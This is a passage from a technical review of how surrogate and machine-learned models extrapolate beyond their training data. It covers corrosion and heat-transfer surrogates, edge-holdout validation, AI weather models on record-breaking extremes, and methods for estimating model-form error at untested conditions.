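The corrosion is chaotic, so two solver runs that start with slightly different noise end in different patterns, and comparing fields point by point would be of little use. Bonneville and colleagues instead compared the spatial autocorrelation of the surrogate and solver fields, which measures how likely two points a given distance apart are to belong to the same material. They also calculated how much the autocorrelation differed between pairs of solver runs. The table shows when the surrogate's error exceeded that difference.

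| Tantalum in the alloy | Training data end | Test ends | Autocorrelation error late in the test | Error exceeds solver-to-solver difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 µs | 9 µs | 15–20% | never |
| 30% | 6 µs | 16 µs | 20–30% | after about 12 µs |
| 40% | 9 µs | 24 µs | 15–20% | from about 9 µs |

For the 20% alloy, the error was below 5% during the training period and grew to 15–20% afterward. Two runs of the solver itself would have differed by more than that, but the same percentage error in the 40% alloy is a real failure. Errors in the quantities of interest, such as how deep the copper has penetrated, followed a similar pattern, rising from under 4% to under 10% for the 20% alloy and from under 10% to 15–20% for alloys with more tantalum.

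In the 40% alloy, corrosion slowed after 9 µs, when the training data ended, but the surrogate kept predicting a roughly constant rate. Bonneville and colleagues suggest that the training runs did not contain the physics that emerges later. The predicted fields still looked realistic, partly because the network's last layer forces every value to lie between 0 and 1. This prevents runaway values but not a wrong corrosion rate.

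Step length also matters, because longer steps are harder to learn but require fewer repetitions. Bonneville and colleagues trained the network to jump 50,000 or 100,000 solver steps at a time. Jumps of 75,000, which it had not been trained on, were slightly worse during the training period and slightly better after it. Checking these results much further ahead is impractical because a single solver run on the larger domain can take months.

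### Steady problems with varying inputs

Extrapolation also causes errors in problems that don't change over time. Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, studied the steady temperature of a heated square plate with fixed edges. Four random numbers determine the pattern of heating. Small changes in them can cause large changes in temperature, so a few cases are far hotter than the rest. They generated 2,000 cases, set aside 1,500 for testing and trained several networks on up to 400 of the others.

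One network was trained to satisfy the heat equation, using 400 cases from the milder of two heat sources. Its largest error in each test case averaged 0.4% of the temperature rise. In the worst case, the largest error was 10.5 K, about 13% of the temperature rise and some 30 times the average. The hottest training case peaked at 766 K, and this test case peaked 17 K higher, at 783 K. The network's prediction rose only 5.7 K above the training maximum, so the predicted peak was too flat.

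Wade and Teferra flagged a test case if its four inputs lay outside the convex hull of the training inputs, or if its predicted peak temperature exceeded every peak the network predicted for its training cases. All the significant errors came from flagged cases. However, many cases outside the hull had small errors, and the large errors consistently occurred in cases with an unusually high predicted temperature. This makes sense because being outside the hull matters only if it changes the output much.

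Checking the output takes little compute because it needs only the surrogate. The check works only if the network extrapolates at least slightly in the right direction. A random forest would never trigger it, because its predictions cannot exceed the largest output in the training data.

Wade and Teferra also gave extra weight to the training cases that the network found hardest, many of them very hot. With 200 training cases from the stronger heat source, this cut the largest training error from 16 K to 7 K but raised the largest test error from 77 K to 97 K. Adding data worked much better. For the milder source, going from 100 to 300 random cases cut the largest test error from 61 K to 10 K. Going from 300 to 400 brought no improvement, and none of the added cases was hotter than the hottest of the first 300.

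How quickly the error grows can also depend on which input leaves its training range. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors*, Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado (2026) built a surrogate for the concentration of a chemical flowing between two electrodes, with an average error of 1% inside the training domain. They then raised one operating parameter at a time above its training range, by up to twice the width of that range, while keeping the others inside theirs. For overpotential, the extra voltage that drives the reaction, this meant values between 0.3 and 0.9 V. The table gives the average error over 1,000 random cases, as a multiple of the error inside the domain.

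| Parameter | Training range | Error beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Overpotential | 0–0.3 V | 27.7× |
| Flow velocity | 0–0.5 m/s | 2.34× |
| Diffusivity | 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ m²/s | 2.34× |
| Inlet concentration | 100–1500 mol/m³ | 1.31× |
| Temperature | 273–500 K | 1.16× |

The relative distance beyond the training range is the same for all five, but the effect on the error ranges from negligible to severe. The reaction rate depends exponentially on the overpotential divided by the temperature. At 300 K, increasing the overpotential from 0.3 to 0.9 V multiplies the exponential factor by about 100,000. Raising the temperature lowers the ratio to values the training data already cover, so it introduces no unfamiliar reaction physics even when the temperature itself is outside the training range.

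The small temperature error is only the difference between the surrogate and its reference model, a finite-difference solver. The test reaches temperatures above 900 K. A water-based electrolyte would have boiled well below that, and the reference model does not include boiling.

The model was less accurate near the corners of its training domain than at flow velocities far outside it. When all five parameters were in the top or bottom 10% of their ranges, the average error was 3.15 times the usual one. These corners make up only 0.2⁵ of the domain, or about one case in 3,000, so they barely affect the average error over random samples.

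Different problems also need a common measure of how far the conditions have shifted. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti et al., 2025) is a benchmark of four industrial simulations: hot rolling of steel slabs, sheet-metal forming, the rotor of an electric motor and a heatsink. It splits the data for each simulation along the input that experts considered most important, with one side for training and the other for testing. Each split has easy, medium and hard versions.

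To check the easy and hard labels, Setinek and colleagues compared the simulated output fields on the two sides of each split. Their measure reflects how well a classifier can tell the two groups apart, from 0 if it can only guess to 2 if it is always right. For the heatsink it rose from 0.77 in the easy split to almost 2.0 in the hard one. For the motor it rose only from 0.21 to 0.42, so even the hard motor split is a smaller shift than the easy sheet-forming split, which scored 0.62. They warn that differences in the inputs alone can mislead about difficulty, much as the reactor tests suggest. Surrogates can be adapted to new conditions, but the gains can be modest. *Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* reports improvements of up to 7% on shifted data.

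### Tests that hold out the edge of the data

Most developers test a model by setting aside a random part of the data. Almost every test point then has training points around it, so the test measures interpolation, at least when the model has few input variables. Setting aside the points at the edge of the data instead gives a better test of extrapolation.

The choice of held-out points can greatly change the estimated error of a surrogate. Suppose a surrogate for the function x² is built from 21 data points spaced 0.1 apart from −1 to 1, joining them with straight lines and extending the last line outwards. Removing a random interior point and predicting it from its neighbours gives an error of 0.01. Removing the last four points and predicting the value at x = 1 gives an error of 0.20. The full surrogate has an error of 4.2 at x = 3. The edge test gives a much better estimate of this error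 than the random test, but it is still too low by a factor of about 20 because x = 3 is much further from the data than the held-out points were.

Yu and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure, which they call extrapolation validation. They sort the data by one input, fit the model to the first 80% and test it on the last 20%. They repeat this with the order reversed, then do both for every other input and for the leverage, which combines all the inputs. They refit methods that involve randomness, such as random forests, 100 times and average the predictions.

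Sorting the data by one input does not put the other inputs outside their training ranges, so each test is still partly interpolation. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate an extrapolation degree, which measures how far the held-out points lie outside the range of the training points. A small error is good evidence of accuracy in conditions further out only when this degree is high.

One study tested models on 1,321 polyimides, a family of heat-resistant plastics, using 29 numbers describing each plastic's structure to predict the temperature at which it softens. On the held-out edges of the data, linear regression, Gaussian processes and a neural network had an average error of about 20°C, close to the measurement error. The average error was about 40°C for tree-based methods and k-nearest neighbours.

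This comparison probably favours linear methods, since the 29 numbers came from an earlier linear regression on the same data. The artificial functions that Yu and colleagues used have a similar bias. Even the one they call nonlinear is almost exactly linear in the inputs the models were given, because its only nonlinear term is at most 0.05 in the training data while the output is above 100. The neural network's success there is expected from Xu and colleagues' theorem, and is little evidence of how it would handle a curved function.

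Testing at the edge of the data can also help to choose between models. Settings such as a kernel's length scale may make little difference inside the data and a large one outside, so a random validation set is of little help in choosing them. *Beyond Limits* (Garcia and Naets, 2025) proposes a method called leave-boundary-out, which holds out the points at the boundary of the data and uses them to make this choice. In tests on synthetic problems and four applications from mechanical, process and materials engineering, models chosen this way consistently extrapolated better than those chosen with a standard split, but lost some accuracy inside the range. They were also usually simpler. The method narrowed the gap between models based on local kernels and those that fit an overall trend, which are in principle better at extrapolating.

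Testing a model on data held out from the edge of the dataset cannot detect a change that begins beyond all the data, such as the yielding of a beam that has only carried light loads. If developers use this edge data to choose a model, they cannot also use it to check the model independently, and the same is true of calibration data. To estimate the model's error, they must hold out a further strip of edge data, which narrows the range left for training.

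## Weather forecasts of events beyond the historical record

Forecasters can check extrapolation far more often than most engineers, because a local weather record is broken somewhere almost every day. Learned weather models predict the state of the atmosphere on a global grid some hours ahead, then use that prediction as input for the next one, like the corrosion surrogate in the previous section. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model.

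*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of learned models on unprecedented weather. It compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which solves the equations of atmospheric motion numerically. The three learned models date from 2022 and 2023 and produce a single forecast for each starting state.

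### The test on records

Zhang and colleagues defined the record for each variable, 0.25° grid cell and calendar month as the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, over land outside Antarctica, heat records were broken 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times. These events are far from independent, since a single heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. Keeping only the largest exceedance per cell and month did not change the ranking of the models, and neither did repeating the test for 2018.

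The definition of a record makes the test slightly easier for the AI models in two ways. A record for March may be an ordinary temperature for June in the same place, so the training data may already include that value. The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was also trained on data up to 2019, which included some values above the 1979–2017 records.

Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is), but Pangu-Weather did not. All three had smaller wind errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the three models at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest for short forecasts and narrowed beyond five days.

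The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft cap near its most extreme training value. A model that cannot predict beyond the record, such as a tree ensemble, would add at least one degree of error for every degree of margin. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

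The AI models also forecast too few records. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser 1.5° grid. ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records, and GraphCast's two-day forecasts contained 3,888. FuXi's ten-day forecasts contained 38 wind records, against 2,676 in ERA5.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

A test that scores forecasts only on days when a record was broken has a flaw that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who forecasts extreme heat every day does well on such a test, because it leaves out the days when the forecast was a false alarm.

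Zhang and colleagues addressed this in three ways. They reported the errors over all days, where a model that habitually exaggerates would do badly. They also calculated the precision and recall of the record forecasts while shifting the forecasts up and down, and HRES had higher precision at the same recall. Finally, they selected the cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, though on a much smaller set of cases.

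Van Velthoven and colleagues also object that selecting by outcome makes even an ideal forecast look biased. Suppose the information available two days ahead implies a temperature of 39°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, and the record is 40°C. These networks learn to produce the single forecast with the smallest expected squared error, which here is 39°C. Assuming a normal distribution, the table shows how far this forecast falls short on the days that pass each threshold.

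| Days included | Average temperature | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.0°C | 0 |
| Above the record, 40°C | 40.5°C | −1.5°C |
| More than 1°C above it | 41.4°C | −2.4°C |
| More than 2°C above it | 42.3°C | −3.3°C |

The error grows almost linearly with the margin by which an event exceeds the record, even though the forecast has no cap. The growth that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that the networks cannot extrapolate.

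Selection does not explain why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, attribute its advantage to a single physical simulation not smoothing towards the average. But if that simulation were a random draw from the distribution above, it would also average 39°C on the selected days and fall short by the same amount. HRES must have had better information about those days, forecast extremes more often, or benefited from a more favourable comparison.

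### Which data count as the truth

Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which each HRES forecast starts. This is standard practice, because the two datasets differ systematically and a model tends to reproduce the one it started from. They also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES again scored better.

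Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against both datasets. The table gives root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts on the 2020 records identified from ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
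| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 K | 1.42 K | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 K | 1.49 K | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For both heat and cold, the ranking of the models reverses depending on the dataset. For wind, HRES has the smallest error with either dataset, so the evidence that these AI models underestimate record winds is firmer than the evidence about temperature. The datasets also differ in which events count as records. The HRES analysis contained 4,102 heat records on this grid, and only 2,548 of them were also among the 7,754 in ERA5.

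### Later models that forecast probabilities

A forecast that is always too cool on record days can still be informative if it is reliably higher before a record than before an ordinary hot day. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted the forecasts of HRES and the same three AI models into probability distributions, based on the outcomes that followed each model's higher and lower forecasts. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 2020 outcomes they used for scoring, so the result is an upper limit on what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

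Newer AI models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, so they can give a record a substantial probability even when their average forecast is below it. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have similar trouble with records, since they learn from the same historical data. Two tests from October 2026 compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Both used scores that count every day, including days without a record. One such score is

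∫ from r to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz,

where r is the record, F(z) the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, y the actual value, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. If no record occurs, any probability that the forecast placed above r adds to the score, so false alarms are penalised.

Wessel and colleagues compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with a physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all the physics-based forecasts, even those made 12 hours ahead. A statistical correction fitted to earlier forecasts reduced the share of records hotter than every physics-based forecast to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% too many records.

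These figures use the HRES analysis as the truth. When ERA5 was used instead, the physics-based ensemble gave better record probabilities at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. But they defined records relative to 1979–2017, and WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so its training data covered the period of some of these records.

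Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records from 1979 to 2021. They tested WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. Scored against ERA5, all four had better tail scores than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the four did better than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold, but two of those did worse than it for the most extreme winds ten days ahead. The small GenCast was worse for wind throughout.

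Much of the gain for heat came from fewer false alarms. At two days, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred, and its score on actual heat records barely changed. The most extreme heat threshold had only 28 cases, many of them probably from the same few heatwaves. For the most extreme cold, WeatherNext 2 improved the score on the events themselves by roughly half, from 0.74 to 0.38 K.

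Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still outperform AI models on record-breaking events. Only a few of the studies addressed such events, nearly all with deterministic AI models, and the review excluded preprints such as the two October tests. Its conclusion therefore applies mainly to the older generation of AI models.

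### Hybrid models

NeuralGCM couples learned components to a physics-based solver for atmospheric motion. Wessel and colleagues tested its 2020 forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above the ground. NeuralGCM beat the physics-based ensemble at most thresholds, but the difference for record-breaking temperatures was not statistically significant.

Other hybrids use an AI forecast to steer a conventional model. Messori and colleagues describe a regional physics-based model of the July 2023 floods in northern China that took its boundary data from Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts of 400 mm of rain were useful 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the boundary data came from a conventional global model. Steering China's physics-based global model towards FuXi's forecasts combined FuXi's better cyclone tracks with the physics-based model's better rainfall and cyclone intensity. Most of these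 studies cover extremes in general or single events, so they provide little evidence about record-breaking events.

### Records that resemble events elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The highest such total in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and location right five days ahead but predicted less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the storm fairly accurately.

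Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in the local record. It could extrapolate from weaker storms in the same place, or it could apply what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data contain many storms between 20°N and 50°N that are of the same type as Dubai's and brought at least as much rain. A storm that breaks a local record can therefore be well within the range of the global data.

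The best evidence for translocation comes from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. They retrained another AI model, FourCastNet, without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, and it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed them from only one ocean, either the Atlantic or the Pacific, the model still had skill at forecasting category 5 storms there.

Nobody has retrained GraphCast in this way, because it would take too much computing. Sun and colleagues instead calculated which inputs affect its rainfall forecast for Dubai six hours ahead, and found some influence from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and eastern Pacific. This is weaker evidence, because a model can use distant inputs without having learned from distant storms. GraphCast also did poorly on the five strongest storms of this type in 2020–2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours.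 Comparable storms are rare anywhere in the training data.

In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) set up a similar experiment for rain. They train one network on a detailed climate simulation of western Europe and another on the same data with the heaviest rainfall masked. They compare how much rain each network and the simulation produce in events of a given rarity. Because the simulation contains the masked extremes, it can be used to check the second network in conditions absent from its training data. Their conference abstract gives no results.

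### Position and intensity

AI models tend to be better at predicting where an extreme event will occur than how strong it will be. In December 2022, a cold front lowered temperatures on the US High Plains by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its timing and location better than operational physics-based models did, but not the abruptness of the change.

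AI models often forecast tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models, but unusual tracks can be harder for them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position in about 90% of the 41 cyclones scored from 2025, and GenCast did so in 78%. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but not for the rare storms that turn suddenly.

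Both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds relative to the HRES analysis, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of it. The ERA5 training data probably contribute to this error, because their peak winds are weaker than those of either AI model. Further training on the HRES analysis did not remove the bias. A network can therefore underestimate a storm's winds even if its training data include many equally strong storms, because the winds in those data are also too weak.

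## Estimating model error at untested conditions from validation results

Most engineers, unlike weather forecasters, have only a few validation experiments, run at milder conditions than the one they must decide about. The model's errors in those experiments are the best evidence about its error at the new condition, but using them requires an assumption about how the error changes with conditions.

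### The area validation metric

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, start with a single number for the mismatch at each tested condition. Repeated experiments at one condition give scattered results, because inputs such as a supply temperature vary from run to run. The modeller measures that scatter and feeds it through the model, so the prediction is also a distribution. Let F(y) be the fraction of simulated results that are no larger than y, and G(y) the same fraction for the measurements. The area validation metric is the area between the two curves,

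d = ∫ |F(y) − G(y)| dy.

The distance d between the simulated and measured distributions has the units of the output. When there are equally many simulated and measured results, d is the average gap between them after sorting each list. For example, simulated temperatures of 80, 82 and 84 K and measured ones of 81, 82 and 87 K differ by 1, 0 and 3 K, so d is 1.3 K. For a single output, d equals the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

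The metric works with very few results and requires no assumptions about the shape of either distribution. However, it counts random measurement error as model error, because that error widens the measured distribution and the model does not simulate it. It can also understate model error when the modeller knows an input only as a range, because the prediction becomes a band of curves and d is zero for any measurement inside the band.

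### Extrapolating the mismatch

The next step is to fit a regression to the values of d across the validation domain. With a straight line d̂(x) through N tested conditions x_i, the 95% prediction interval at a new condition x is d̂(x) ± P, where

P = t s √(1 + 1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²).

Here x̄ is the average tested condition and s measures the scatter of d around the line. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and is large when there are few experiments: 3.18 for five and 12.71 for three. The estimate of model-form uncertainty is

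U = max(d̂, 0) + P.

The maximum is needed because a falling line eventually drops below zero, and a negative mismatch has no meaning. Roy and Oberkampf then extend the predicted range by U on both sides.

Suppose five experiments at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give d = 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.6 K. The fitted line rises by 0.39 K per unit of x, and s is 0.08 K. At x = 3, in the middle of the data, d̂ is 1.80 K and P is 0.28 K, so U is about 2.1 K. At x = 8, d̂ is 3.75 K and P is 0.49 K, so U is about 4.2 K. If the model predicts 300 K at x = 8, the range is 295.8 to 304.2 K before other uncertainties are included.

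Most of the increase comes from the line. P grows by only 0.2 K because it covers uncertainty about which straight line fits best, but not the possibility that the trend is curved. If the mismatch were exactly 0.1x², the same five experiments would give U = 5.4 K at x = 8, while the true mismatch there would be 6.4 K. Roy and Oberkampf allow other forms of regression, but five points are rarely enough to determine which form is right.

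### A wind tunnel nozzle

Roy and Oberkampf apply the procedure to a hypersonic wind tunnel, where air expands through a nozzle to about eight times the speed of sound and becomes very cold. Below 80 K the air can condense, which spoils the flow and may damage the object under test. The temperature at the start of the test section must therefore stay at 80 K or above with 95% confidence. A single run of the model at the operating pressure of 20 MPa gives 85.3 K.

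The three validation experiments, at 7, 10 and 12 MPa, use synthetic data. Roy and Oberkampf generated the data from the model itself, with an assumed bias and random error, so the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it. At 10 MPa the ten synthetic measurements average 82.4 K, about 2.9 K colder than the model predicts. The values of d at the three pressures are 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 K.

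The mismatch falls slightly with pressure, so the line gives 2.30 K at 20 MPa, less than in any of the experiments. P is 0.97 K despite the large value of t, because the three points lie very close to the line. The total, U, is 3.27 K.

Two of the model's inputs are also uncertain. One is the temperature of the air supply, which varies randomly from run to run with a mean of 1200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K. The other is the state of the boundary layer, the slow-moving air along the wall. At 20 MPa nobody knows whether this layer is laminar (smooth) or turbulent. A turbulent layer is thicker, so it would reduce the effective radius of the airflow from 0.14 m to 0.13 m.

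Roy and Oberkampf treat the supply temperature as a probability distribution and the radius as an interval with no assigned probabilities. They choose ten radii, run the model with 100 random supply temperatures for each, and plot ten cumulative curves. The region between the outermost curves, called a probability box or p-box, gives a range of probabilities for each temperature. They widen the box on each side by 3.27 K for model form and by 0.86 K for the numerical error of the simulation grid.

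They conclude that the probability of falling below 80 K is between 0 and 25%, so the tunnel fails the requirement and needs hotter supply air. The 25% may be too low. The test-section temperature is proportional to the supply temperature, which gives it a standard deviation of 2.8 K. A normal distribution with that standard deviation, centred on 85.3 K and shifted down by 4.1 K, gives a probability of about a third. The tunnel fails with either figure. Without the shift, the probability would be only about 3% and the tunnel would have passed, so the decision depends on the error terms.

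The metric also discards the direction of the error. The model predicted temperatures that were too high in all three experiments, yet the method widens the range upwards as much as downwards. This is deliberately cautious. Roy and Oberkampf would rather show decision makers the mismatch than remove it by adjusting the model.

Adding up worst cases can also make a result too vague to use. The National Research Council describes a system that fails if any of its 15 components fails, each with a failure probability between 0.002 and 0.007. The worst-case range for the system is 0.03 to 0.10. Treating the 15 probabilities as independent and uniformly distributed shrinks the range to less than a third of that width. However, the narrower range depends on the assumption of independence, which a shared manufacturing fault would break.

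### A discrepancy function

A Bayesian alternative keeps the direction of the error and uses it to correct the prediction. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) uses the earlier equation for model-form error, in which the discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the model's output η(x, θ). It gives the parameters θ a prior distribution, models δ as a Gaussian process, and updates both together with the measurements. The prediction at a new x is the model's output plus the estimated discrepancy, with a probability distribution for the remaining error.

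Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied how well model error at untested conditions can be estimated for a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The model is η = βx, where the true efficiency β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) first fits β without a discrepancy term. The table gives the estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

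| Range of effort in the data | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the estimate more certain without bringing it to 0.65, and the best-fitting value depends on where the data lie.

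In a second example, the quantity of interest is the peak temperature of an object that warms in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The true peak is 12.17, at time 2.24, but the model has the wrong cooling law. Fitted to 91 measurements taken before time 1, it predicts a peak of 19.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Fitted to measurements up to time 2, it predicts 14.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Even when fitted to measurements up to time 4, which include the peak, it predicts 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08, four standard deviations from the true value.

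Adding a Gaussian process discrepancy to the simple machine fixes interpolation. The prediction at x = 1.5, inside the data, improves as measurements accumulate. The estimate of β becomes much less certain, and more data do not sharpen it. The reason is that β and δ are confounded. For any β at all, the discrepancy

δ(x) = (true output) − βx

reproduces the data perfectly. A β of 0.65 with a large negative discrepancy fits as well as a β of 0.565 with a small one, so only the prior distributions can favour one over the other.

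This matters beyond the data, because the Gaussian process discrepancy returns to its mean of zero there, leaving a prediction of βx. Suppose the data cover efforts up to 4 and the fit settles on β = 0.565. At x = 6 the model predicts 3.4 and the true output is 3.0, but at x = 20 it predicts 11.3 and the true output is 6.5. Using the correct efficiency of 0.65 would increase the error at x = 20, giving a prediction of 13, so the correct parameter helps extrapolation only if the discrepancy is also right.

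The error bar does not make up for this. Far from the data, the discrepancy adds a constant s² to the variance, and s² reflects the misfit within the range of the data. With β = 0.565, that misfit is at most about 0.1, compared with 4.8 at x = 20. The uncertainty in β widens the interval as x grows, but O'Hagan warns that the intervals may still be too narrow.

The remedy is to give the model more information about the discrepancy δ. Friction has no effect at zero effort and wastes more work as effort rises. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan therefore required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. O'Hagan concludes that such knowledge improves the chance of estimating the parameter correctly, and that extrapolation needs even better knowledge of how δ behaves outside the range of the data.

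The National Research Council reaches a similar conclusion from its falling-ball example. A simple correction to the gravity-only model adds α × height to the fall time, where α depends on the ball's radius and density. This fits the three tested balls, but the committee trusts it less than a drag term for drops from greater heights, because it is not derived from physics.

### When nobody has measured the quantity of interest

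Both approaches need measurements of the quantity being predicted, and Roy and Oberkampf say their framework does not cover cases without them. *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) addresses such a case, in an exercise set by Sandia, a US national laboratory. An invented company owns 450 storage tanks, one of which has failed a safety check. The question is whether the stress in the tank walls might exceed the strength of the metal. The company has measured how far the walls of some tanks move under load but has never measured the stress.

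Choudhary and colleagues used u-pooling to turn the measured displacements into substitute stresses so that they could compute d for stress. U-pooling finds the percentile of each measured displacement within the model's predicted distribution of displacements, then takes the stress at the same percentile of the predicted stresses. They estimated that the probability of failure could be as high as 0.0034, above the limit of 0.001, and judged the tanks unsafe.

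The conversion assumes that errors in the model's displacements accompany errors in its stresses, which may not be true. In Choudhary and colleagues' own sensitivity analysis, displacement depended most on the metal's stiffness, while maximum stress did not depend on it at all. If the assumed stiffness is wrong, the displacements will show a mismatch even when the stresses are right.

*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) explains why adding a discrepancy function to a model's output cannot determine the error in an unobserved quantity. The measured quantity and the quantity of interest need separate discrepancy functions. No data exist for estimating the second function, and it cannot be inferred from the first without further assumptions.

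Their solution is to put the error term where the error arises. Many physical models combine equations that nobody doubts, such as conservation of mass and energy, with less reliable formulas for quantities that those equations need. Let u be the state of the system, r the scenario (its geometry and loads) and τ the quantity that needs a formula, such as the stress in a material. The model is then

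E(u, τ; r) = 0, with τ = τ_m(u; θ) + ε_m,

where E stands for the trusted equations, τ_m is the unreliable formula and ε_m is a random term for its error. The measured quantity and the quantity of interest are both functions of u and τ. Measurements of the first therefore provide information about ε_m, and the trusted equations carry that information to the second.

This also changes what counts as extrapolation. The scenario for a new building includes its shape and loads, which may be unlike those of any tested structure, but the formula for stress depends only on local conditions such as strain and temperature. If these stay within the range of laboratory tests on the material, using the formula is interpolation, even for a new building.

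### The oscillator with a warming damper

Oliver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. They treat Newton's second law as reliable, and the formulas for the spring force, −kx, and the damping force, −cv, as unreliable. Here x is position, v is velocity, and k and c are constants. In the simulated system, however, the damper warms as it absorbs energy, which changes c. The data are positions at eight times after release, with small random errors, for masses of 1 and 2. The task is to predict the maximum speed of a mass of 5.

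Oliver and colleagues consider three states of knowledge. In the first, the modellers believe the formulas and only fit k and c to the data for a mass of 1. The fit is tight and its errors are small, but the model fails a plausibility test on the same data. The test calculates the probability, according to the model, of a result less likely than the one observed. At several time points, this probability was one in a million or less. Oliver and colleagues reject the model because its stated uncertainty cannot account for even these small errors, and so cannot be used to predict the size of the errors at a mass of 5.

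In the second state, the modellers suspect the damping formula is wrong but do not know how. They could fit the data well by letting c vary randomly. Oliver and colleagues still refuse to extrapolate, because without knowing what causes the error, they have no reason to expect the error at a mass of 5 to resemble the error at 1 or 2.

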